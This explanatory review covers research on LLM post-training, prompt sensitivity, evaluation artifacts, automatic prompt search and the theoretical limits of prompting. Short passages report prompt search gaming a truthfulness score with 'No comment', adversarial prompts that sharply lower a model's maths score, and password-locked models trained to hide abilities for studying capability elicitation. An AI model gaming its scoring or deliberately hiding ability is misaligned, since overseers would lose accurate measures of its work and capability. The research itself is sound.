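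Nobody can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on its probability under the base model, without checking whether the answer is right. It repeats this ten times for each block of text, so it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

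| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (accuracy in %) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained with GRPO on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sampling the base model at a low temperature was enough to produce two thirds of GRPO's gain in mathematics, so ordinary sampling makes the base model look much worse than it is. Unlike GRPO, power sampling also matched the base model's pass@k at large k.

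On another model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling scored far higher than GRPO on programming, but that comparison is weak because GRPO had barely improved the model's mathematics and had lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Later results are mixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a faster method for sampling from the same distribution, with similar or better accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons. However, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found little benefit on AIME problems for the base model Qwen3-4B. Power sampling scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token, and 10.0% on the 2022–2024 problems, compared with 11.1%. It also nearly doubled the share of replies without a final answer, to 22.4%. Power sampling makes likely answers even more likely, which helps only if those answers tend to be right, and on hard problems they may not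 be.

### When to use a reasoning skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted the sentences in reasoning models' output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector to produce that behaviour when added to the base model's internal state, much as a function vector makes a model perform a task.

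They then built a hybrid. The base model wrote the answer, but when the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the hybrid added the vector for the kind of step that the reasoning model was about to take. They measured how much of the difference this closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the version trained by reinforcement learning 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gain from training. Across four such pairs and three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain on average, although the vectors affected only 5–12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, the average recovery was 11%. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds or changes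 the skills themselves. Yue and colleagues had already found the same contrast by a different method.

Control experiments suggest that timing and content both matter. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the hybrid recovered about 77% of the difference, but only 20–28% when it chose the category at random. Random vectors made the base model worse. The hybrid needed the trained model beside it at every step to decide when to act, so it does not show that a prompt could get the same performance from the base model. On harder mathematics with a 32-billion-weight model, it recovered only about 50–60% of the gain. The rest might be new ability, or the vectors might be too crude to reproduce it. Venhoff and colleagues point out that the same doubt applies to the low figure for distillation.

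Reasoning training affects some behaviours more than others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that the three behaviours this training strengthened most remained more common in reasoning models than in ordinary instruction-trained models, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. At the largest size, the instruction-trained models had caught up with or overtaken the reasoning models on behaviours that the training changed little.

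### Could longer or better training add abilities?

When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem during reinforcement learning instead of 8, pass@128 improved slightly. They left open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model when the training follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

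The arithmetic of GRPO shows why this is plausible. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer, so in practice the model cannot learn from that problem. If training on easier problems raises its success rate to 1%, about one group in 13 will contain a correct answer, and the model can start learning from the hard one. The same improvement would raise pass@256 from 0.03% to 92%. By the usual measure, the model would have gained an ability, even though the base model could have produced every one of its solutions.

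Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a capability the model had before training. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so a solution doesn't count just because the model could have produced it. The solution has to be likely enough to find in a realistic number of attempts, and someone must be able to recognise it among the failures. For a user who asks once and can't check the answer, moving from 10% to 28% is a real improvement, regardless of the results at 256 attempts.

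The experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion weights and much less training than a leading developer can do. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on a commercial model unless its base version is public.

### Writing prompts for post-trained models

After post-training, a prompt mainly has to supply what training could not, such as the facts of the case, the intended reader and any limits on length or content. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3, which made stating them more useful. They also found that it could answer as if a false premise in the prompt were true, so including unchecked assumptions is risky.

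Similarly, in OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss, the developer writes the instructions and a setting controls how much the model reasons.

Independent evidence on such advice is uneven. Manik and Wang's comparison gives some support for letting a reasoning model work out the steps itself, though not for every such model. Lin and colleagues tested Vicuna and Llama-2-chat with the system prompts the models' developers recommended, but they reported no scores without those prompts, so their results cannot show whether the advice helped.

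## Why small changes in wording and format change the answer

Post-trained models accept the same request in many forms and should give the same answer to each, but often they don't. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. A change as small as a capital letter, a synonym or the word "please" can affect the output.

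Researchers can measure a model's sensitivity to wording and format by comparing its average test score under different prompts, or by checking whether each answer stays the same. If a new wording corrects 50 answers in a test of 1,000 and makes 50 others wrong, the average score stays the same even though 100 answers changed.

### Order, labels and separators

The early results came from few-shot prompts. Four demonstrations can appear in 24 orders, and the choice of order adds no information about the task. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared orders on 11 text classification tasks, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. Some orders came close to the best results known at the time, while others did no better than guessing. Even the largest models were sensitive to order, and an order that worked well for one model did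 not reliably work well for another.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) looked for the cause of this sensitivity. With four labelled film reviews in the prompt, the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights ranged from about 54% to 93%, depending on which reviews were used and in what order. The model favoured the most frequent label in the prompt, the last label, and label words that are common in ordinary text. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, the first bias favours "positive" and the second "negative".

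To correct these biases, they kept the demonstrations but replaced the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A". Any preference that remains can't come from the question, so they divided it out:

calibrated score = p(label | demonstrations, question) / p(label | demonstrations, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 when the input is "N/A" and 0.6 when it is a real review, with the rest going to "negative". Calibration divides each answer's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A". This gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". On GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy depend less on the choice of prompt. The method needs the model's probabilities and a fixed list of answers, so it is hard to use on free-form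 chat replies.

Even the characters between the parts of a prompt can change the answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied separators, spacing and capital letters, for example by writing "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage:". On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights differed by 76 points between formats. That was the most extreme case, but the effect persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction training.

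### How a small difference spreads through the network

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation based on the vectors inside the network. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let y be the correct next token. If the vectors are close together, then

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how fast the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The product of two vectors can't be larger than the product of their lengths, so the change in log probability is, approximately, at most

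‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.05 and the vectors are 10 apart, the limit is 0.5, so the second prompt can raise or lower the probability of the answer by a factor of at most about 1.65. A network could keep this limit low by bringing the vectors of paraphrases closer together from layer to layer.

The opposite happened in the models they tested. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several tests. On science questions from the ARC Challenge test, the distance between equivalent prompts in the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank in later layers, but too slowly to keep the limit from rising.

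Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier, in which much of the network brings pictures of the same class closer together. The comparison is not quite fair, because they scaled every ResNet vector to length 1, which limits distances to at most 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling, so some of the growth could come from vectors being longer in later layers.

The formula also gives only an upper limit on how much the probability changes. The probability hardly changes if the difference between the vectors is at right angles to the gradient, and the approximation becomes unreliable when the vectors are far apart. Making the two vectors equal at a chosen layer consistently reduced prompt sensitivity. This supports the explanation, though later layers would be expected to give more similar results anyway when they start from the same vector. All 11 models tested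 had 4 billion weights or fewer, and most were several years old, so it is unclear whether the vectors for paraphrases move apart in the same way in a leading 2026 model.

The type of change also matters. In Qwen1.5 with 4 billion weights, spelling mistakes moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capitals, and then by synonyms. A spelling mistake often splits a word into different tokens, while a synonym leaves the prompt's other tokens unchanged. Reordering the words in the template had a larger effect than replacing one.

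A difference in a model's internal activity between prompts it fails and prompts it gets right may not be the cause of the failures. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The object should not affect the answer, but the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of 255 for the seven other objects. A component of the model's internal vectors that seemed to represent cryptographic keys was strongly active on the failed prompts, which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of "keys". If this had caused the failures, removing the component should have raised accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

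Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words affect the answer. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. The effect of the combination is

v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

where v is the log odds of the correct answer when the model sees only those words and a mask hides the rest of the sentence. Larger combinations work the same way. When a trivial change to the template, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", changed the model's answer, about half of the important effects changed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them either changed sign or became more than twice or less than half as strong.

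Across 50 open models, instruction-trained models were less sensitive by this measure than base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Demonstrations in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were generally more sensitive than models that use all of them. These results are consistent with the finding by Sclar and colleagues that some sensitivity remains even in larger and instruction-trained models. But the measure concerns internal effects on partly hidden sentences, and these effects can change greatly without changing the answer a user gets.

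### When the scoring creates the difference

Some reported sensitivity comes from how testers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates on six tests. For multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities of the options, as in the original tests of GPT-3. For some open questions, a program extracts the answer and compares it with the expected text, so a correct answer in different words may count as wrong. Hua and colleagues also had the models write out their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each matched the correct answer in meaning.

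With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, ranged from 25% to 90% on ARC Challenge, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of models was also more stable with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

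| Test | Models | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the program could recognise different ways of writing the same formula, and it did as well as the judge. A fixed program is therefore adequate if it accepts every correct form. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same results on ARC Challenge, so the stability probably doesn't depend on the particular judge.

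Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for averages on easy tests. On GPQA Diamond, however, the rank correlation was 0.50, so the template still considerably affected the order of the four open models.

Individual answers were also less stable than the averages. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. For Gemma 2, the figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond and 14% on ARC Challenge.

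The average score can stay stable while individual answers change because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose that for 140 questions in a test of 1,000, each new template makes the answer right or wrong at random, like an independent coin toss. The standard deviation of the total is then √(140 × 0.25), or about 6 questions, which is 0.6 points. That is close to the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma 2 on ARC Challenge.

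### One test in 26 configurations

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, reports much larger differences in newer models. It covers 12 open instruction-trained models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four well-known tests. Each model answered every question in 26 configurations that an ordinary tester might choose. In 24 of them, the model wrote an answer, with four prompt formats and six orders of the options. The other two used likelihood scoring, which takes the option text with the highest average log probability per token after the question:

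score of an option = (1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens of the option)

where T is the number of tokens in the option. The score of gemma4-31b, the best model in the standard configuration, ranged from 31% to 89%.

Parupudi then varied one choice at a time and counted the questions that a model answered correctly every time. The models averaged 75% in the standard configuration alone.

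| What varied | Configurations | Correct in all of them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 6 | 59.8 |
| Prompt format | 4 | 39.6 |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31.4 |
| Everything | 26 | 10.8 |

The three scoring configurations hurt performance the most on average, and for nine of the 12 models. One would expect them to hurt it the least, because there were fewer of them and so fewer chances for a model to fail.

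However, likelihood scoring changed the prompt as well as how the answer was read. Its two prompts contained the question but not the list of options, because the program scored each option separately. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without that list. Readers who consider this a different task will want to know the range without likelihood scoring.

The preprint doesn't report that range, but its list of winners implies a minimum. The best score of gemma4-31b, 88.6%, came from a written answer. In one configuration with options numbered 1 to 4, the second-place model scored 52.5% and gemma4-31b was not in the top two. It therefore scored at most 52.5% there, so its scores on written answers alone range over at least 36 points.

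Changing the option labels or the instruction affected gemma4-31b's score more than reordering the options, which changed it by less than two points in the standard format. With the options in their original order, the model scored 88.0% with plain letters, 82.3% with letters in parentheses and 75.1% with a longer instruction. With digits, it scored at most 60.2%.

Even these differences may come partly from scoring errors. Each model could write only eight tokens, and the scoring program searched for a separate letter from A to D or digit from 1 to 4. It counted a reply without one as wrong, even if the model had started with a sentence and run out of tokens before giving its choice. The program also converted replies to capitals before searching for a letter, so it could count the word "a" as option A. Parupudi recorded how many replies the program could not read but left separating them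 from wrong answers to future work. The results thus support Hua and colleagues on the importance of scoring, but they don't show how often the new models' choices actually changed.

If testers don't report the configuration, the cause makes little difference for a leaderboard. gemma4-31b came first in 16 configurations and qwen3-14b in eight, including all six that used digits. Mixtral-8x7b was eleventh in the standard configuration but came first, by three questions, in one that used likelihood scoring. The study does not cover proprietary models, long answers or reasoning before the answer. Differences between the harnesses that run agents raise further problems.

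### Opinions and open-ended requests

A factual question has a right answer that can keep a model's replies stable. Questions about opinions have none, and Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether this makes the replies less stable. They used three sets of objective questions and three surveys of political views and values, with models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question and type of change, they measured

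consistency = number of times the most frequent answer occurred / number of prompt versions

| Type of change | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
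| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The first row needs caution because the paper does not clearly say whether the researchers converted answers back to the original letters after moving the options, as they did after substituting labels. If they compared letters alone, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent because that option's letter kept changing. Without that row, the averages are 0.91 for objective questions and 0.86 for subjective questions, so the gap is smaller but remains.

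Some of the measured change may come from the answer scales, because the measure counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a full change of answer, just like a move to "strongly disagree". Still, a single reply to a survey question is weak evidence of a model's political views, especially since format, which has nothing to do with politics, had one of the largest effects. The results are hard to repeat because the paper names the model families but not the versions.

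*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewording affects answers to open-ended requests. One model rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, a second answered them, and a third graded the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less between versions of an instruction when their average was higher. The study calls this a scaling law, but part of it follows from arithmetic. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 35, the one low score reduces the average from 90 to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16. Some of the rewrites also added ambiguity or irrelevant background, so they changed more than the style.

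The instructions with high and stable scores tended to use technical terms and specify exactly what to do, as in "validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs". Rewriting prompts this way reduced variation in programming tasks by about 41%. The more precise wording also adds information that the vague wording lacks, so the gain may come from that information rather than from the phrasing itself.

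### Politeness, threats and tips

Popular advice is to say "please" to a model, promise it a tip or threaten it. Researchers at the Wharton business school tested such tricks in a series of reports. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the GPQA Diamond questions many times, with wordings such as "please" and "I order you". Politeness helped with some questions and hurt with others, and the differences largely cancelled out over the whole test.

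The third report, also from 2025, similarly found that offering the model a tip or threatening it generally had no significant effect on average scores on two difficult multiple-choice tests, although either could greatly raise or lower performance on single questions. The researchers could not tell in advance which questions would benefit, so these tricks are of little use to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

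A change in wording can also appear to have a large effect on a single question by chance, because models often draw their tokens at random. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, whatever the wording, and a tester tries each of two prompts 25 times on every question. The difference in accuracy between the prompts has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points per question, so several questions will probably show a difference of 30 points or more. To confirm that a wording helps with one of these questions, the tester has to repeat that question with new samples.

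### Expert personas

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an experienced mathematician. The fourth Wharton report (2025) tested persona prompts on six models using difficult factual questions. Expert personas generally did not improve accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered it.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, University of Southern California, 2026) found that the effect of a persona depends on the task. The experiments covered six open models and personas of different lengths. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of harmful requests in JailbreakBench that models refused when the prompt described a "safety monitor".

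| Test (score in %) | No persona | Shortest persona | Longest persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 71.6 | 68.0 | 66.3 |
| Refusals on JailbreakBench | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.9 |

Longer persona descriptions reduced accuracy more and produced more refusals. On MT-Bench, where a model grades written answers from 1 to 10, matching personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60. They also raised scores for writing and role-play, but lowered them for programming by 0.65, the humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10.

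In one example, a writing persona led the model to add a subject line and a list of the points that needed feedback to an email to a supervisor, and the grade rose from 7 to 9. In another, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona it correctly answered 35/36, because only a double one adds up to less than 3. With a mathematician persona it claimed that nine outcomes give less than 3, and its grade fell from 9 to 1.5. This drop shows how much a single answer can change, but it isn't typical of mathematics questions, where the average loss was only 0.10.

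Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens behaviour from instruction training, such as tone and format, and interferes with knowledge from pretraining. This fits the losses on MMLU and the gains in writing, but it fits MT-Bench less well, because scores rose for reasoning and fell for mathematics. Part of the gain in science may also come from a grader favouring well-structured answers, since the persona added no facts.

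By contrast, almost any persona raised the reasoning, programming and science scores of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whether or not the persona matched the subject. Expert personas had no clear advantage over random ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer prompt, which may have triggered more of the reasoning these models had learned.

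## What a better prompt can and cannot bring out

Nobody can tell in advance which tip or persona will help with a task, so people who need good results try several prompts and keep the best. A program can do the same with many more prompts. Such a search gives a better estimate of what prompts can achieve than a few handwritten attempts, but it can't show that no better prompt exists.

### Searching for a prompt with a program

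Automatic prompt search looks for the instruction with the highest average score. To estimate that average, it needs development examples with known answers and a way to score the model's replies.

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced an early method called APE, which works in four steps:

1. Show a language model a few inputs and outputs, such as "cat → cats", and ask which instruction could have produced them. Sample about 50 instructions.
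2. Test each instruction on a few examples, discard the weak ones and test the rest on more examples.
3. Optionally, ask the model for variations on the best instructions and go back to step 2.
4. Keep the instruction with the highest score.

On 24 short language tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did at least as well with APE's instructions as with human-written ones. The average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 0.810 with APE's instructions and 0.749 with the human ones. Most of the gain came from sampling many candidate instructions. Step 3 improved the typical candidate, but the best one usually stayed the same.

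APE also searched for a better version of "Let's think step by step" and found a sentence that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ends with a reminder to get the right answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%, a small gain compared with the 30 points the original sentence had added.

A search for better prompts can also find ones that exploit the scoring rule. When Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that made answers to a set of tricky questions more truthful, some of the top-scoring instructions got the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but tells the user very little.

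### Revising prompts after reading the errors

APE uses only the score of each instruction. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the text that a model and its tools produce while working on a task, such as reasoning, search queries and error messages. GEPA runs a prompt on a few training examples and gives the resulting text to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. It repeats this until its budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

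GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next by comparing how the prompts score on each validation example. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, B solves only problem 4, and C solves problems 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A solves everything C does and more. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A method that always revised the best prompt overall would ignore B, even though B solves a problem that A doesn't. On four tasks, always revising the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

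Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model's weights. Both started from the open model Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task (score in %) | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
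| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about six points higher on average. The paper reports that it needed up to 35 times fewer attempts, but this figure comes from the most favourable task and counts only the attempts GEPA needed to find its best prompt. Its total budget was between 3 and 13 times smaller. GEPA used most of its attempts to compare candidate prompts. Before it found its best prompt, it learned from errors in at most 737 attempts per task. So few may have been enough because an error message contains much more information than a reward of 0 or 1.

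GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where the original prompt left out something important. For the second search in HotpotQA, the original prompt contained only a list of the input fields and an instruction to write a query. GEPA's version added that the query should find documents the first search had missed and should not paraphrase the question. The model could probably already write such a query, but the original prompt didn't include the query's purpose. GRPO did better on AIME, where the task is clear and the mathematics is hard. But the six-point difference is only about two of the 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that weight training works better there.

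The prompts GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 62.0%, compared with 65.2% for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Reordering demonstrations adds no information about the task, and the best order often differs from model to model. The transfer of GEPA's prompts therefore suggests that much of their benefit comes from the task information they contain.

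The same algorithm can also search for prompts that lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues had it add irrelevant trivia to an otherwise complete instruction, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model had copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Someone who saw only the 10% score might have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

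### What a search can guarantee

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve every case of such a problem. The proof uses transformers designed to make the search difficult, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find a good prompt for a real model. But it does mean that a good prompt may exist even when a search fails to find one.

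A successful search can mislead as well, because a prompt may fit the development examples by luck. Let L be the greatest allowed length of the prompt, T the size of the vocabulary and N the number of examples. With probability 1 − δ, the success rate on the examples differs from the true rate, for every possible prompt at once, by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

Keeping this below 10 percentage points takes about 183,000 examples for a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.05. Yu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of examples must grow with prompt length.

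Real searches need far fewer examples because they consider only a tiny share of the possible prompts. If a program compares 50 instructions written before it had access to the test examples, a standard bound gives the same guarantee with about 380 examples. That guarantee no longer holds when the program keeps revising its prompts in response to the scores, so testers need new examples for the final measurement.

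### Soft prompts

A text prompt can use only the vectors that the model has for the tokens in its vocabulary. A soft prompt replaces these with vectors that training can set to any value, while the model's own weights stay fixed. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 numbers that training can adjust. The vectors need not correspond to any words, so people usually can't read a soft prompt.

Every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, since training could in principle arrive at the vectors of the same tokens, but most soft prompts have no equivalent in text. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) trained the prefix's vectors inside the network's layers as well as at the input. Training only the input vectors gave significantly worse results. Performance improved as the prefix grew to 200 positions for summarising and 10 for describing tables, then dropped slightly with longer prefixes.

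Training a soft prompt by gradient descent requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services often don't provide. Programs such as APE and GEPA need only the model's replies.

### What a prefix changes in the attention step

Soft prompts have limits too. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed what happens in an attention head when something comes before the content, meaning the text that the model has to process. Suppose the head gives content token j the attention weight aⱼ when there is no prefix. A prefix with value v₀ takes a share α of the attention, which leaves (1 − α)aⱼ for each content token. The output becomes

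α v₀ + (1 − α) Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The sum is the output without the prefix. The prefix therefore scales that output down and adds a vector, called a bias. (For a prefix with several positions, v₀ is a weighted average of their values.)

If two content tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the prefix takes half the attention, their weights fall to 0.4 and 0.1, so the first still gets four times as much as the second. If a new task required the head to attend mainly to the second token, fine-tuning could achieve this by changing the matrices that produce the queries and keys, but no prefix could. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefixes cannot teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns.

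The equation is exact only if the content vectors entering the layer stay the same. That is true in the first layer, but the bias changes the vectors that later layers receive, so their queries and keys can change too. A prefix can therefore indirectly change how later heads distribute their attention. A prompt that gets the model to write out steps also adds new tokens with their own queries. The result describes a single attention step well, but it doesn't determine which tasks a large model can do when prompted.

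Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive limits from the Bayesian account, in which a prompt changes how much the model believes in each task from its pretraining. Imagine a model trained on flips of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. If the prompt gives the first coin a probability of w, the model's prediction for heads is

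0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)

which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. No sequence of flips can make it predict heads with probability 0.99, but changing the weights can. This applies to an ideal Bayesian predictor. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues, once trained on enough regression tasks, also solved tasks outside their training set.

### Transformers built to be prompted

Other theorems seem to imply the opposite. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. We can think of the weights as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the prompt as the program it runs. Among results on approximating functions, Petrov and others (2024) calculated how closely a prompted model with a single attention head can approximate certain functions.

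In these proofs, the researchers choose the weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out that training is not guaranteed to find such weights or come close to them. A proof that some transformer can run any program therefore gives no reason to expect that GPT-4.1 Mini can.

Even when weights with this property exist, the prompt may have to supply most of the ability. If a model decodes a cipher by following a complete decoding program in the prompt, this shows that it can follow the program, but not that it could decode the cipher if simply asked to.

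Yu and colleagues prove that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer of the ordinary kind they define can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with a small loss if the prompt's length may grow only as a fixed power of the answers' length. Specifying long, arbitrary answers takes a long prompt. But as the prompt gets longer, the question makes up a smaller part of the context, and the transformer's answers to two similar questions become more alike.

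| Result | Weights | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | Any | Within one attention step, a prefix leaves the ratios between content tokens unchanged |
| *Ask, and it shall be given* | Chosen for the proof | Some prompt exists for every computable function |
| Yu and colleagues | Any, with ordinary attention | Text prompts of limited length cannot produce every possible set of answers |

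The results are compatible because the second shows only that one specially designed network exists, and prompts could still have little effect in most other networks. Yu and colleagues note that the earlier positive theorems used either soft prompts or purpose-built transformers. They also prove a positive result themselves, that a network designed for a known set of questions can give any answers up to a fixed length.

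Their paper also warns that very long prompts can "dominate" the answer, so that questions of the same length with the same last token all get the same reply. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this starts in a real model. GPT-6 Astra finds the requested passage in up to a million tokens with near-perfect accuracy, which suggests that the limit for that task is beyond a million tokens. The theory also predicts that a short prompt loses influence as the answer grows very long. The paper recommends keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's, but this advice is weakly supported, because the paper proves only that certain constructed transformers avoid both problems this way.

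### Abilities hidden behind a password

Nobody knows exactly which abilities an ordinary trained model has, and theory can't settle it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could check how much of that ability other methods recovered.

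By one definition, a capability is hidden from someone who doesn't know any reasonable prompt that brings it out. In a translation test, a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary would not be reasonable, because the dictionary provides much of the ability.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance with surprisingly few examples. For programming and mathematics, one good worked solution was often enough, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives much less information about how to answer than a full solution does. On a task of explaining errors in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never raised the score to the level reached with the password.

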